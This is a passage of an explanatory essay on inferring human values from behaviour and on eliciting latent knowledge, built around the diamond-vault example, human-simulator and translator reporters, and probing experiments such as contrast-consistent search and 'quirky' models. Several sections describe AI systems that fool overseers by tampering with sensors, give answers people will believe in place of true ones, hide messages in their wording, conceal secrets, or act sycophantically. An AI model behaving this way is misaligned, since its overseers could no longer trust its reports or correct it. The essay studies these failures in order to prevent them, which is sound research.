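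The instruction helps only if the system applies the concept, and Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, give some reason to doubt that it will. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, two models from 2024, about two imaginary currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one experiment, the prompt gave examples of people's preferences, such as 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. Because the currencies were equal in value, these choices show only that people prefer more money. Yet when the models then chose between a lottery and a fixed sum, they favoured the currency that people had supposedly preferred.

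In another experiment, the models read abstracts of scientific papers on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. One paper put the weight of a loss at 1.96 times that of a gain, another at 1.31 and a third at 1.07. The papers described loss aversion as a bias. The models then decided whether to accept a series of bets, and their choices were more loss-averse when the paper they had read reported a stronger bias.

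The prompt instructed the models to use only the information in the abstract, which may have encouraged them to copy it. The experiments also measured the models' own choices, not how they evaluate other people's choices. A model might be able to explain why loss aversion is a mistake and still reproduce it. That difference is what matters for value learning, though, because a system can label a pattern as a bias without using the label to decide what to discard.

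Another source of evidence is the process that produces a person's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one possible hand could beat, and she stays in even though Bob is betting very confidently. She may want the money and have judged from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation. Someone who could inspect the procedure Alice follows, and who knew what each part of it stood for, could see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner. A language model has no access to Alice's brain, so for now it has to rely on what she says and on what she does in other games.

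### The goal that predicts best

At the intentional level, the world model may contain a variable for Dana's goal that researchers could read. They could also check its sign by increasing the variable and seeing whether the model predicts that she will go to more trouble for biscuits. This would show which explanation of Dana the model uses.

However, training selects that explanation because it predicts well. Armstrong makes this point in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* by distinguishing Dennett's intentional stance from what he calls the preference stance. People adopt the intentional stance to predict what someone will do, and the preference stance to work out what someone wants so that they can satisfy it. The goal that best predicts a person's behavior may be a poor account of what that person wants.

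Suppose Dana has resolved to give up biscuits but gives in on nine evenings out of ten. A model that assumes her goal is to eat biscuits will be right on nine of those evenings, while one that assumes her goal is to give them up will be right on one. Stich's example of Smith, who buys chocolate that he knows will give him hives, has the same structure. A good model would probably represent both the craving and the resolution, since together they predict what Dana says as well as what she does. But nothing in its training marks either as what she really values. Dana could reasonably object if an AI system served the craving by keeping the cupboard full, or if it served the resolution by locking the cupboard.

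A separate variable for belief is more straightforwardly useful. If Dana opens the cupboard because nobody told her about the drawer, a model that represents her belief can explain her action without attributing to her a preference for empty cupboards. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) applies the same idea to people who evaluate an AI system's work. In one example, an evaluator looks at code without noticing its security flaw. Her feedback is compatible with more than one reward function, including one that is wrong about the flaw. In a variant, the researchers can recover the correct reward even though she misreads the code, because they know exactly what she believes about what she sees.

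Researchers would also need to recognise the goal variable when they found it. Wentworth doubts that a person's values would correspond to a single neuron, and points out that nobody knows what type of mathematical object to look for. The object might be a ranking of outcomes, a set of separate concerns, or something that changes as the person thinks. So far, experiments give little evidence that language models contain a variable for people's goals, let alone one for what people would endorse.

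### Why the model of human error matters most

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a conclusion similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's with a less formal argument. In *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard*, he imagines that researchers have unlimited computing power and a table showing what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thought this problem was wide open, even though it assumes away the difficulty of predicting people.

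Christiano explains that accuracy is the wrong standard. A perfectly accurate model of Dana predicts that she will walk to the empty cupboard when she is tired, and a robot that copied the model would walk there too. To do better, the robot has to distinguish this mistake from her wish for a biscuit. It needs the error model, which Christiano calls "the main affair", to work out what to discard and therefore what to keep.

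Christiano expects a simple model of human error to be good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, where people behave roughly rationally, but not for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that science will discover a correct error model, because the most principled answer to what the human brain optimises is probably reproductive success, which is not what most people mean by their values.

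Centaur illustrates his point. It was trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, and that training gave it no information about which choices were mistakes. Further progress of the same kind would make it better at imitating those choices, including the mistakes.

### How far a small error spreads

No error model will be exactly right, so it matters how much damage a wrong one does. In the 20 evenings after Dana learned about the drawer, she went to the empty cupboard on four of the five when she was tired and on one of the other 15. Suppose an engineer applies the standard formula with β set to 1 and allows her reward to depend on whether she is tired. The estimated reward is higher for the drawer by ln 14, or about 2.6 units, when she is rested, and higher for the cupboard by ln 4, or about 1.4 units, when she is tired. The formula assigns the highest reward to whatever a person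 does most often, so it turns a systematic mistake into a value. If the engineer instead assumes that tiredness does not affect her reward, the estimate is higher for the drawer by ln 3, or about 1.1 units. This correctly identifies what she wants but understates how strongly she wants it.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compared the effects of several kinds of irrationality in simulations. Irrational behaviour was sometimes more informative than rational behaviour, as long as the learner modelled the right kind of irrationality. Wrongly assuming that the person was rational apart from random noise did much more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead takes a small reward nearby and misses a larger one further away. A learner that makes this wrong assumption infers that the person doesn't care much about the difference between the two rewards.

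The first theorem in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a nearly correct model of a person can lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. For tasks with a continuous range of actions, given any set of observed actions and any assumed model, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person who is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation. Yet the squared error between that person's true reward and the inferred one is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the learner happened to observe, so they consider it unlikely in practice.

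Their second theorem is more encouraging. Let θ* be the numbers that specify the true reward, and θ′ the numbers the learner infers. Let *D* be the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed model, over the situations the person encounters. Under a condition on how behaviour depends on reward,

average of ‖θ′ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*

where *c* measures how sharply the fit worsens as the numbers move away from their best values. Halving the divergence therefore halves the bound on the squared error. The condition roughly says that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further will not make the action attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when the chocolate improves. Hong and colleagues found that many ordinary biases satisfy this condition, but they also give a simple navigation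 problem that violates it.

The researchers tested the idea on ten people playing a game where they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players did not allow enough for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. The error shrank steadily as the researchers made the assumed model more like the real players. This is good evidence that better models of people can help, but the reward was a single number, the position of the pad, and the researchers knew the correct answer, which is not available for a person's values in most of life.

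*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to go directly from behaviour to reward, using examples from tasks where the reward is already known, instead of writing an error model. With enough data, the method gives the best possible estimates under standard assumptions, even if the behaviour is clumsy or consists of gestures. It came close to the maximum score on an earlier benchmark for suboptimal behaviour and also worked on simulated robot tasks.

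Here the normative assumption is in the labels. Someone has to know the reward for each training task, which is easy if the experimenter has asked people to move a block to a target. The method also requires people to behave the same way in the training tasks as they do where the network is later used. If Dana fetches blocks efficiently but organises her evenings badly, a network trained on the block task would have no basis for telling her bad habits from her preferences.

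### Reusing the values already in the model

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth proposes training in two stages instead of inferring human values from behaviour with a hand-written error model. Engineers first train a network to predict the world. Wentworth gave a 70 per cent chance that such a network would learn a simple representation of human values. Engineers then train a second learner, which can use the first network, on data about what people want, such as ratings of an AI system's actions. If the first network has the representation, reusing it may be the easiest way for the second learner to predict the ratings. Noisy ratings could then lead it to an accurate concept of human values, much as somebody who already knows what an apple is can tell from a few blurry photographs that apples are meant.

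But the process that produced the ratings also explains them. People who rate answers may prefer long or confident ones, miss errors, and become careless late in the day. A learner that models these tendencies will predict the ratings better than one that models what is good for people. Wentworth therefore thinks the data must be good enough for human values to be a useful guide to them, but bad enough that the learner cannot work out the details of how people collected them. He says it may be impossible to meet both conditions.

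More data can make things worse by favouring a model of the raters over a model of human values. Suppose, using invented figures, that a learner that reuses the representation of human values predicts 80 per cent of the ratings, which leaves about 0.72 bits of error per rating. A learner that models the raters predicts 90 per cent, which leaves about 0.47 bits, but takes 3,000 more bits to describe. The total description is shorter with human values up to about 12,000 ratings, and with the raters after that.

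The window also depends on the level at which the world model represents people. A model with psychological variables may already represent people's tendency to trust confident speakers and to overlook mistakes when tired. If the second learner can reuse those variables too, describing the raters might take only 60 extra bits, and that description would become the shorter one after about 240 ratings. So the detailed knowledge of human error that seems to be needed to separate values from biases also makes it easier to predict the biased ratings directly. The human simulator, which answers as a human observer would, is a version of the same failure.

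Wentworth estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that this route would produce an AI system aligned with human values if the first network has a simple representation of them. His overall estimate was about 10 per cent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He expects developers to try many kinds of training data and keep the systems that seem to do what people want, which may bring them closer to the window. But this process also selects for systems that only appear to work. He considers such deception, even if unintended, the most likely way for the plan to fail.

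Wentworth thinks that if the plan did succeed, the result would be better than anything inverse reinforcement learning could offer. The system would pursue a basically correct model of human values instead of an approximation, so people could use it to design its successor without small errors growing from one generation to the next. But they would have no reliable way of knowing that the plan had succeeded.

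Reward models are a partial test of the proposal. A reward model is a network that scores an AI assistant's answers, and developers use the scores to train the assistant. They usually build it by further training an existing language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model is therefore a second learner that starts with whatever the first one knows. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on two families of language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

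Reward models based on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those based on Gemma gave them to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original language models, before any preference training. They then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human choices, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma required roughly 100,000 choices or more. Reward models based on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000.

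These results support the first half of Wentworth's proposal, since the second learner clearly reuses what it finds. They give less support to the second half. If both language models had the same accurate representation of human values, and both reward models had used it, the reward models should have agreed. Among the original models, larger ones also generally differed more in how strongly they favoured "freedom" or "love", which one would not expect if they were converging on a single representation. One-word answers are a crude measure, though, and a language model's favourite word may reflect the tone its developers gave it more than its knowledge of what people value. Llama and Gemma may both represent Dana's values accurately, and the reward models may have inherited something else from them.

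## What each level implies for honest reporting

Engineers would not need a system that has learned human values if they had one that truthfully told them what its plans would lead to, so that they could judge the results themselves. But training for honest answers has the same weakness as training on ratings, because a learner can score well by modelling the people who supply the data.

### A diamond and a camera

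In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate the problem with a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's locks, traps and sensors. Its world model, the predictor, uses the start of a camera recording and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People say which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos.

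Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. Most action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they would approve these too. But the predictor must represent the tampering to predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond. This information is latent knowledge, which the model contains but does not output. Extra cameras would help for a while, but the system might find plans that fool those too.

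Christiano and colleagues would add a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Nobody can reliably label the cases in which people are fooled, so engineers would train the reporter on cases that people understand and hope that it also answers honestly in the others.

### Two ways to answer

The report models both the predictor and the human observer as Bayes nets, diagrams in which each node is a variable and each arrow shows that one variable depends on another. Suppose the observer who labels the videos is Dana. Her net includes nodes for whether the diamond is in the room, whether anyone has tampered with the camera, and what the video shows, with arrows from the first two to the third. The predictor's net may have no node for the diamond. It could instead have a node for each point in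 space, with a value that represents whatever is at that point.

The direct translator converts the predictor's nodes into Dana's. It finds the diamond among the points in space, sets her first node to match, and answers from that node. This assumes a solution to the pointers problem, since Dana's idea of a diamond must correspond to something in the predictor. The human simulator uses only the recording, the actions and the predicted video, and answers with what Dana would conclude from them.

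Suppose that before she sees the result, Dana thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the diamond is safe and, independently, a 0.1 per cent chance of tampering. She expects to see a diamond if either is true. When one appears on the screen, the probability she should give to its really being there is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.001) ≈ 99.99 per cent

The predictor may give a 99 per cent chance that a thief has put a picture in front of the camera and left with the diamond. In that case, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

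| What happens | What the camera shows | Translator: is it there? | Simulator: is it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it from behind a picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only cases like the first two, both reporters get a perfect score. If the data also include a case like the third, Dana labels it "yes", which matches the simulator's answer but not the translator's. A translator that gave her label a probability of one in 1,000 would lose about 10 bits on each such mistake, so ten mistakes would cancel out the advantage of having a description up to 100 bits shorter than the simulator's.

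Christiano's comments on *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* add that the same correct answer can be worded in many ways, so a learner that has to match a person's wording needs to know a good deal about how that person thinks. One remedy is to penalise an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than an alternative. Christiano and colleagues also point out that if 10,000 examples are enough to learn the honest reporter, training can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000.

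### The cost of simulating Dana

Even with perfect labels, the simulator may be easier to learn. In *a problem and three ideas*, Christiano explains that a world model with people in it already has most of what it needs to predict their answers, while the translator must also specify how the model's variables connect to language. In his illustration, the world model takes a trillion bits, the simulator adds 1,000 and the translator adds 10,000, so a preference for short descriptions selects the simulator.

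At the intentional level, Dana's belief about the diamond is already a variable, and the simulator only has to read it. But Christiano argues in *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* that simulation can be shorter than translation even if the AI system had no other reason to model people. When the system's concepts differ greatly from ours, the simplest way to connect the two may be to generate a video and work out what a person would conclude from it.

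Neither essay compares levels of abstraction, but their reasoning extends to that comparison. In an invented example, a reporter's answers draw on 500 human concepts. If each concept matches one variable in the predictor, the translator needs about 20 bits per concept to pick that variable out of a million, or about 10,000 bits in total. If the predictor uses unfamiliar variables, each concept takes 2,000 bits, for a total of 1 million. The simulator takes 1,000 bits in total if it can reuse a model of people, and 200,000 if it has to build one from the labels.

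| How the predictor represents people | How it represents objects | Simulator (bits) | Translator (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and goals | Familiar variables | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Beliefs and goals | Unfamiliar variables | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Unfamiliar variables | Familiar variables | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Unfamiliar variables | Unfamiliar variables | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |

The translator is shorter only in the third row, which is roughly the combination Yudkowsky's later view predicts. Such an AI system would be a poor source of human values but, on these figures, a relatively good source of honest answers about diamonds. It would be worse at reporting whether a guard is frightened, because the translator would have to express fear in unfamiliar variables.

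A model trained on text is unlikely to be in the third row, however. The simulator needs Dana's answer rather than her belief, and a model that predicts what people write already produces answers like hers, whatever variables it uses. Christiano and colleagues describe a system that makes long-term forecasts from alien principles of sociology, without referring to any individual's beliefs. That system should still predict individuals' statements well, so engineers could end up with the simulator.

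A mechanistic model could also get Dana's answer by simulating her in front of a screen and reading what she types. This simulation would be short to describe but would take an enormous amount of computation. Low-level variables may therefore make a simulation slower without making its description longer.

### Penalties on length and time

Christiano and colleagues examine proposals by looking for any conceivable case in which the training produces a bad reporter. They reject a proposal if they find one such case, even if the proposal might work in practice. The Alignment Research Center later held a contest that drew 197 entries, and its *ELK prize results* gives counterexamples to all the main families of entries.

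An obvious first step is to collect better data by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool Dana, and then report what happened. A simulator of Dana would get these cases wrong, but one that reasons better than Dana with the same human concepts could get them right, for instance by checking all hundred software flaws that a person might think of exploiting. It would still miss tampering that relied on physics no human understands.

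Penalising complexity might favour the translator, because the simulator has to include a whole model of human reasoning and the translator needs only definitions of the concepts in the question. This can fail when the predictor is very large, because the translator gets longer with each layer between the predictor's variables and ours, from solid bodies to molecules, atoms and fields, while the simulator stays the same length. The report also considers using a separate reporter for each question. If the predictor had one variable for the diamond and another for Dana's belief about it, the translator and the simulator would each need about 20 bits, and a single labelling error could determine which one training favours.

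Christiano and colleagues consider a limit on computing time more promising. To answer a question, the simulator must work out what Dana would infer from the video, while the translator can often look up something the predictor has already computed. This advantage disappears if Dana's inferences are easy to reproduce and the translator has to read very many nodes, because in a predictor with ten trillion nodes, even a quick operation on each takes a lot of computing time. A time limit would probably rule out a neuron-by-neuron simulation of Dana, but not a simulator that had learned a compact model of her from the labels.

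Another version rewards reporters for using variables that the predictor computes early. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, while the simulator has to wait for the video. The counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor can compute that Dana will believe the diamond is safe before it can compute whether the theft will happen. A reporter that stops as soon as either the truth or her belief has been computed answers sooner, and is wrong if the thief succeeds. A separate variable for her belief would make this shortcut easier to learn.

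### Answers that vary or conflict

Several contest entries started from the fact that the simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. If the diamond is safe in one world and stolen in another but the video is identical, only the translator's answers differ. Engineers could therefore reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center objects that a bad reporter could use that state to pick randomly among the stories Dana would find consistent with the video, so its answers would vary a great deal without tracking the diamond.

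A related proposal penalises sudden changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose that in a series of thefts, the thief puts a picture in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the movement falls between two frames. The world changes only slightly between attempts, but the simulator's answer flips when Dana can no longer see the picture go up. Whether the penalty helps depends on the predictor's variables. If the predictor describes the world in sentences, inserting "not" barely changes the description but makes it describe a very different world, so the honest reporter's answers will jump too.

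Engineers can also compare answers across many cases. In an example from the report, an innocent-looking action has a 49 per cent chance of leading to tampering, but Dana thinks the chance is 1 per cent. The vault has a separate 1 per cent chance of stopping the thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. In those cases, Dana considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the simulator reports each in about 25 per cent of all cases but almost never reports both. If the two reports were independent, they would coincide in about 6 per cent of cases. The translator reports tampering in 49 per cent of cases and a successful defence in 1 per cent, and the two coincide about as often as chance predicts.

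The strange negative correlation would reveal the simulator, unless it learned to look for such patterns and adjust its answers. Christiano and colleagues expect that some such strategy always exists. They are much less sure that it would take less computation than answering honestly, and in 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that the whole problem has a solution that works even in the worst case.

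### Keeping minds out of the reporter

If the danger comes from a model of Dana, engineers could try to prevent the reporter from having one. Some contest entries proposed training a second network to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, and penalising the reporter when the second network succeeds. But the reporter could contain a scrambled model of Dana that no other network can use. If simulation is much simpler than translation, scrambled simulation may still be simpler than translation.

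Engineers might instead withhold information about people from the whole system. In *avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information*, Christiano doubts this would work. Anything people have made reveals something about how they think, and the system may be able to infer their concepts from the training answers alone. He also dislikes relying on secrets that an increasingly capable system might work out.

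Both methods would also make some questions harder to answer honestly. A reporter that could not model minds could describe the diamond, but it could not truthfully answer questions about the people around it, such as whether a guard knows about the broken lock, because that requires representing what the guard believes.

### Routing predictions through human concepts

Another family of proposals makes honest translation useful to the predictor. Partway through a prediction, the predictor translates its state into human concepts and passes the translation to another AI system that reasons as a person would, perhaps much faster. The predictor then translates the result back and continues. A faithful translation would let the second system do some of the work. Simulating Dana wouldn't save the predictor any work, because it would have to finish its own prediction to determine what she would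 see.

But unfaithful descriptions could be even more useful. The predictor could describe an imaginary room where a computer is running whatever calculation the predictor needs. The second system would work out what the computer does next, and the predictor would use the result. The description would use only human concepts but have almost nothing to do with the vault.

Rewarding a reporter for answers that help another AI system has a similar weakness. The reporter could encode information in its wording, or in its answers to questions people cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. These proposals therefore push a model to use human concepts without ensuring that it gives them their usual meaning. The same could happen with beliefs and goals. A network forced to predict Dana through a variable labelled "belief" might use it to store her tiredness.

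### Finding Alice's opinion

Experiments on language models offer a simpler test, because researchers can ask questions to which they know the answers. A method called contrast-consistent search tries to find what a model knows without any labels. It gives the model a question followed by "yes", then the same question followed by "no", and trains a probe to assign each version a probability of being true. If these probabilities are *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, the probe minimises

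[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term makes the probabilities add up to one, and the second discourages the probe from assigning 50 per cent to everything. The hope was that few things in a model besides knowledge would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies these conditions perfectly. A probe can set *p*⁺ to 1 and *p*⁻ to 0 when the property holds, and swap the two values when it doesn't. "Dana would say yes" is such a property. The proof does not show that training will find such a probe, so they also ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

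In one experiment, "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Methods that had identified whether a review was positive now did no better than chance, and many of the probes detected the added word instead. In another, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copied and assigned her a random opinion of each review, and the probes learned her opinion. In a third, the prompt described Alice's general position but not her answer for each text. For texts about companies, almost half the probes trained with contrast-consistent search learned her view, though they differed from the others only in their random starting values.

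The reviews' real sentiment was still visible in Chinchilla's activations, but it was less prominent than Alice's opinion. The model therefore had separate information about each, and the method had no way to choose between them. The prompts made Alice unusually prominent, and in an instruction-tuned version of another model, the result was as clear only when the opinion was much more emphatic. But Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods that rely on consistency to have the same problem, confusing a model's knowledge with that of a character it simulates.

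### Models trained to err for Bob

Labels can resolve this ambiguity if a probe trained where people know the answers also works where they don't. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the arithmetic task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he agrees that 12 + 34 = 56. The researchers made 96 such models from eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

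The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. A probe could have learned either to find the correct answer or to predict what the model was about to say, because the two are the same on Alice's prompts. In the middle layers, the probes mostly found the correct answer. The best type of probe closed 89 per cent of the gap between a probe that follows Bob's errors and one that follows the truth. When they trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it still closed 75 per cent.

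Contrast-consistent search closed 54 per cent of the gap in the harder test, but only 15 per cent when the researchers trained it on everyone's questions without labels. They also built a detector that used only Alice's easy questions as examples of normal activity. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This is encouraging evidence that a model can keep the truth in its activations while it outputs someone else's answer. However, the researchers created Bob's errors with a small amount of extra training, and the same model still needed the correct answers for Alice. A model rewarded from the start for matching people's judgements might not compute a separate answer when those judgements are wrong. These experiments also had people who knew the right answers to the hard questions, and the vault's engineers would have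 no one who did.

### Recovering secrets

More recently, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). The word did not appear in the training data or the prompt. The researchers recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its activations.

The same group extended this work in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). One of their models gave replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. In the most effective methods, the researchers wrote the opening words of a reply and the model revealed the secret as it continued, so they didn't need to examine its internals. This works because the model had learned to keep the secret only in one kind of conversation.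 This method might not help with a human simulator, which would give Dana's mistaken answer however the reply began.

*MechELK* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders and activation patching to locate knowledge inside the model, tests whether the findings are causal, and then steers the activations to elicit that knowledge. It identified latent knowledge in 78.3 per cent of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report the model's latent knowledge. Unlike an external decoder, the persona has direct access to the model's internal state. But it is still a reporter, so if people's labels shape its answers, training could teach it to give answers those people would find convincing.

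*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use a model's knowledge of evaluators. The model is trained under oversight of varying quality and is told how good the oversight is. In deployment, it is asked for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea in its contest and objected that a model could learn how each level of oversight in the data produces its labels, then behave unpredictably at a level absent from the training data.

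### Answers that follow the user

AI assistants already show some of the behaviour that the human simulator would produce, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users' misconceptions. Mallen and colleagues, citing Sharma and others (2023), consider reliance on human feedback the likely cause. *Observation Interference* (2024) cites two further sets of experiments in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead people. It also argues that an assistant that fully shares a person's goals might sometimes hide observations for that person's benefit, so an assistant can mislead someone without having conflicting aims.

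These findings support the prediction that models learn to give answers people agree with if people reward those answers. They are weaker evidence that models do this by simulating people. A human simulator has to work out what someone would conclude from evidence, including conclusions she has not stated. A sycophantic assistant can instead copy an opinion from the user's message, much as a model can answer a question about James and the World Cup by copying "Los Angeles".

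An experiment could test whether an assistant is simulating the user or simply agreeing with her. The user would describe some misleading evidence without giving an opinion, and the assistant would also receive a fact that shows why the evidence is misleading. If the assistant's answers matched the wrong conclusion she would draw, and changed when the researchers changed what she had seen, it would be simulating her. If it gave the wrong answer only after she stated it, simple agreement would be a better explanation. The experiment would also need cases where the user is right, as in Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data.

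### Separate routes to the truth and to her belief

Steele and colleagues found that some models have separate routes to Anna's belief and to reality, which would help engineers build an honest reporter. They could connect the reporter to the reality route, then check their work by disabling the belief route. A direct translator's answer about the diamond should not change, while a simulator that used the belief route should stop giving Dana's answer. Nobody has published this test on a case like the vault, and a scrambled simulator could pass it. The test would be hard even to attempt with unfamiliar variables.

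The same separation would help a dishonest reporter. To mislead Dana reliably, a system needs to know what she believes and which evidence would change her mind, and this information is easier to use if it is already in a compact form. The system also needs to keep the truth separate from her beliefs, because a model that confused the two would make her mistakes and be unable to exploit them.

Christiano's proposal in *a problem and three ideas* deliberately includes both routes, giving the model one output for what a person would say and another for the true answer. The first part of the model's description specifies both outputs and half of the trillion-bit world model, which takes half a trillion plus 11,000 bits. The other half of the world model, which includes the details of how people behave, must make the two outputs agree on a set of carefully labelled questions. If only one in 2^10,000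 possible descriptions of people meets this condition, imposing it saves 10,000 bits. The total is then a trillion plus 1,000 bits, the same as for the simulator alone.

The proposal removes the simulator's advantage in length but does not favour the honest output. Christiano suggested adding questions on which a careful labelling process catches the mistakes of a simpler one, so that predicting the simpler process no longer fits the data. He expected further work to change the details.

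Existing language models may not have the right second route. In the experiments by Steele and colleagues, "reality" is the cup's colour as stated in the sentence. A model can learn from text to separate that from Anna's belief, because writers often tell readers something that a character does not know. Text contains no such examples for mistakes that every writer shares. A reporter connected to this route might correct Dana when she has missed something that other people know, but still repeat mistakes that everyone makes.
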